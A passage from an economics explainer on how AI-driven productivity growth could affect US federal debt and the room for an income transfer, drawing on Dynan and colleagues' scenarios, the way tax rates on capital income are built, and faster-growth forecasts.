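A new retiree's Social Security pension depends on past wages, so starting pensions rise with productivity. After retirement, the pension rises only with prices. Someone who retires with $24,000 a year still has $24,000 in today's money twenty years later, even if average wages have grown by half. CBO also holds Medicare spending fixed for the first ten years of its faster-growth projections. Higher incomes disqualify some families from Medicaid. Defense and other annually approved spending was 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025. By 2056 that share falls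 to 4.5 percent under the method Dynan and colleagues use, and to 4.0 percent under CBO's.

In the affordability formula, this is a fall in e, the share of GDP already committed to other spending, while the tax terms hardly move. Dynan and colleagues doubt that e would fall. Neither revenue nor federal spending on annually approved civilian programs has shown a trend relative to GDP for sixty years, so they call the improvement at least partly illusory. If future governments kept all spending in step with GDP, only 9 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would reach 166 percent of GDP.

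Debt forecasts also depend on interest rates, which CBO expects to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. If rates stayed where they were, debt would be another 12 points lower after thirty years. Foreign investment in the United States might hold rates down, while heavy spending on data centers could push them up.

### How the tax rate on capital is built

In the scenario with higher inequality, the top fifth of households receives all the extra income. CBO estimates that these households paid 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes in 2022, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, a difference of 5.3 cents on each extra dollar. Extra income averages about 7 percent of GDP over the thirty years, so the higher rate raises about 0.37 percent of GDP more a year, or 11 points in total. Medicaid savings are smaller in this scenario because poorer families' incomes do not rise,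 which helps explain why debt falls by only 10 points more than it does with shared gains.

The scenario with job losses has the same effect on debt because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up for the lost labor. In that scenario, about 3 million people are out of work at any time because of AI, more than lost their jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Dynan and colleagues do not estimate what those people would cost in benefits.

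When capital takes all the gains, the extra income faces a tax rate of 15 percent instead of 25.9. Dynan and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. New investments that earn only the normal return face a rate of about 10 percent, an average of roughly 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings.
2. Pure rents and income from existing assets face the 21 percent corporate tax and then about 9 percent on capital gains. The owner keeps 0.79 × 0.91, or 72 percent, so the combined rate is 28 percent.
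3. Half of AI's capital income falls into each group, which gives 19 percent.
4. An allowance for tax evasion reduces this to 15 percent.

The result is close to the 14.5 percent that Nayebi uses for the United States. It explains why doubling the growth rate lowers debt by the same 49 points as in the scenario with higher inequality. If top earners' labor shared in the gains and the 25.9 percent rate applied, debt would fall by 94 points.

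The Schumpeterian question of how much profit is rent affects the budget through Dynan and colleagues' assumption that half of AI's capital income is normal return and half comes from rents and existing assets. Each extra percentage point on the tax rate lowers debt by about 4 points in this scenario. If all of AI's capital income were normal return, the same method would give a tax rate of 8 percent, and debt would fall by only about 20 points. If all of it came from rents and existing assets, the rate would be 22 percent, and debt would fall by about 78 points. The difference in debt between these two cases is larger than the difference between the shared-gains and higher-inequality scenarios.

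### How much room this leaves for a transfer

A fall in debt after thirty years can be turned into a yearly payment. If the interest rate on debt roughly equals the growth rate of GDP, a transfer of 1 percent of GDP a year adds about 30 points to debt over thirty years. The transfer that would use up the whole improvement is then:

| Scenario | Transfer, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Gains shared in proportion | 1.3 |
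| Gains shared, spending keeps pace with GDP | 0.3 |
| Capital takes all the gains | 1.6 |
| Same growth, top earners' labor shares in the gains | 3.1 |

All of these are far below the 11 percent of GDP it would cost to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, and debt would still climb to 175 percent of GDP in every row. When capital takes all the gains, a labor share that starts at 60 percent of GDP falls to 44 percent. Total wages are the same as without AI, so workers as a group need nothing by Tabarrok's measure. Restoring their share to 60 percent would cost 16 percent of GDP, ten times the available room.

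Other budget estimates also find that growth helps but does not close the gap. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could reduce the deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036. They add that effects specific to AI, such as longer lives, could offset more than half of that reduction.

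In the Budget Lab at Yale's most optimistic case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, the debt would level off relative to GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The Budget Lab estimates that the deficit would be 1.6 percentage points of GDP smaller under favorable productivity growth, and 0.8 points smaller after accounting for labor market effects, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

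### Scenarios with much faster growth

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the GDP gain is 32 percent and the labor share is 45 percent by 2030. Dynan and colleagues reach almost the same figures in 2056 when capital takes all the gains. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, compared with 4 percent in the modest one, and unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent.

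GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in all three scenarios because investors respond to AI by adding capital. In Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, it rises only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. Forecasters who agree about productivity can therefore disagree about GDP and about what a government can afford.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that growth at the extreme scenario's pace would give policymakers options that are "unimaginable today". The tax rates of Dynan and colleagues suggest more modest options. Total wages are unchanged in that scenario, so the extra revenue has to come from capital income, which is higher by about 33 percent of the GDP the country would have had without AI. Taxing that extra income at 15 percent would raise 3.7 percent of the larger GDP, and taxing it at 25.9 percent would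 raise 6.4 percent. Restoring the income of cognitive workers alone would take 9 percent. Clark's optimism therefore depends on Congress taxing capital more heavily or letting other spending fall further as a share of GDP.

Forecasts of even faster growth depend on what happens to the tasks that AI cannot do, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links. Suppose tasks that make up 30 percent of costs become 99 percent cheaper. If buyers can replace one task with another fairly easily (σ = 1), output roughly quadruples. If substitution is harder (σ = 0.5), output rises by 88 percent, and it would only double even if those tasks became free. The short formula would give a gain of 30 percent, but it is accurate only for small savings.

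Korinek and Donghyun Suh examined the limiting case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually do all of it and wages collapse, possibly after a long rise. If some human work is always too complex for machines, wages can keep rising. Markets in their model are competitive, so the income that workers lose goes to owners of capital as a return on their capital rather than as monopoly profit.

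GATE, a model published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, makes automation depend on investment in computing. Growth funds more computing, which automates more tasks and raises growth again. The process is slower because tasks complement one another and because rapid investment costs more. Unlike Schumpeterian models, GATE has no rival firms that win and lose monopolies.

RAND ran a growth model many times for the years 2025 to 2045. In these runs, economies that use AI agents grow an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than economies that limit AI to tools, and are nearly four times as large by 2045. A steady 3.8-point advantage would make them only about twice as large, so a minority of extremely fast runs probably raises the average. The result also depends on a large assumption made outside the forecast, that developers solve the problems of AI safety.

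Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth. They think 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and even that would roughly double income in 15 years. For growth to reach double digits, AI would have to automate the whole economy quickly, including research. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces. Firms would need customers and a reason to invest, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to destroy little value. Moll and Imas expect at least some of these conditions to fail.

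Dynan and colleagues point out that rich households save a large part of their income, so if nearly all gains go to them, demand could persistently fall short of what the economy can produce. In that case a transfer would pay for part of itself by putting idle workers and machines to use. Their debt figures don't include this effect.

Charles Jones stresses weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Dynan and colleagues cite his finding that income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even though important technologies arrived at irregular intervals. Each technology may have only replaced the fading boost from the one before. If AI does the same, it will add little to the growth already in CBO's baseline, and there will be little extra revenue to redistribute.

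Experts disagree for similar reasons. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Better AI systems alone would therefore not bring the forecasts together. Experts in the survey strongly favored targeted policies such as retraining, while the general public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

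### What the forecasts leave out of Schumpeterian theory

The short formula takes improvements in AI as given, and Dynan and colleagues take the growth rate as given. Neither includes firms that do research because they expect to profit from it. This omission can make a transfer look too cheap or too expensive, depending on which effects are missing.

A forecast that adds a new tax but keeps the growth rate fixed makes the transfer it funds look more affordable than it is. Dynan and colleagues say that a higher tax on capital would reduce investment and growth, but their debt figures assume current tax law, so the problem arises when someone uses them to argue for a transfer funded by a new tax. In the Aghion–Howitt example, with the response that Akcigit and colleagues measured among inventors, a 30 percent profit tax without deductions lowers growth by 0.4 percentage points a year. AI adds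 about 0.5 points a year to GDP growth in the scenario with shared gains, so such a tax would cancel most of the growth that was supposed to help pay for the transfer. Letting firms deduct research spending would avoid the loss of growth but leave little profit to tax.

Leaving out AI's own contribution to research has the opposite effect. Aghion and Bunel count only the automation of goods and services, but they expect new ideas to raise growth permanently, not just during adoption. Aghion's extra 0.4 points a year would make the economy about 13 percent larger after thirty years. If he is right, forecasts that omit this growth make a transfer look less affordable than it would be. The size of the gain is hard to check, and Aghion and Bunel warn that someone still has to test the millions of materials or molecules that AI proposes.

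Forecasts that add up the profits of AI companies overstate the tax base when those companies replace others, because most of a new leader's profit takes the place of the old leader's. Dynan and colleagues avoid this error by starting from total GDP. But they apply their tax rates to all of the extra GDP, including the part that only replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment, and AI hardware loses value quickly. If a quarter of the extra capital income went to replacing it, the effective rate on the extra GDP would drop from 15 to about 11 percent, and debt would fall by about 34 points instead of 49. Faster replacement of firms and machines therefore leaves less for a transfer than forecast.

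Profits that block entry slow the spread of AI. The short formula can capture this through the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate. Aghion and Bunel put this share at 50 percent, which assumes that computing gets cheaper every year for the firms that buy it. If the suppliers of chips and cloud services kept the whole saving as profit, the share would stay at 23 percent, and the forecast would drop from 0.68 to 0.31 points a year. Aghion and Bunel also warn that today's technology giants dominate AI from the outset, whereas the giants of the computer revolution first raised productivity and only later discouraged new firms.

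Blocked entry also turns more of capital's income into rents, which the government taxes at a higher rate. Suppose barriers to entry turned all of AI's capital income into rent, taxed at 22 percent, but halved the extra growth. By the method of Dynan and colleagues, debt would fall by about 41 points after thirty years instead of 49. A forecast that ignores market power could understate the money available in the first years, but it overstates the amount later because the lost growth accumulates.

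Large rents also give their owners a reason to resist taxes. Dynan and colleagues worry that waiting until capital's share of income has clearly risen might rule out some policies, because the people who gained would by then have more influence. They suggest that Congress could pass a law in advance under which the government would start buying company shares once capital's share rose above a preset level.
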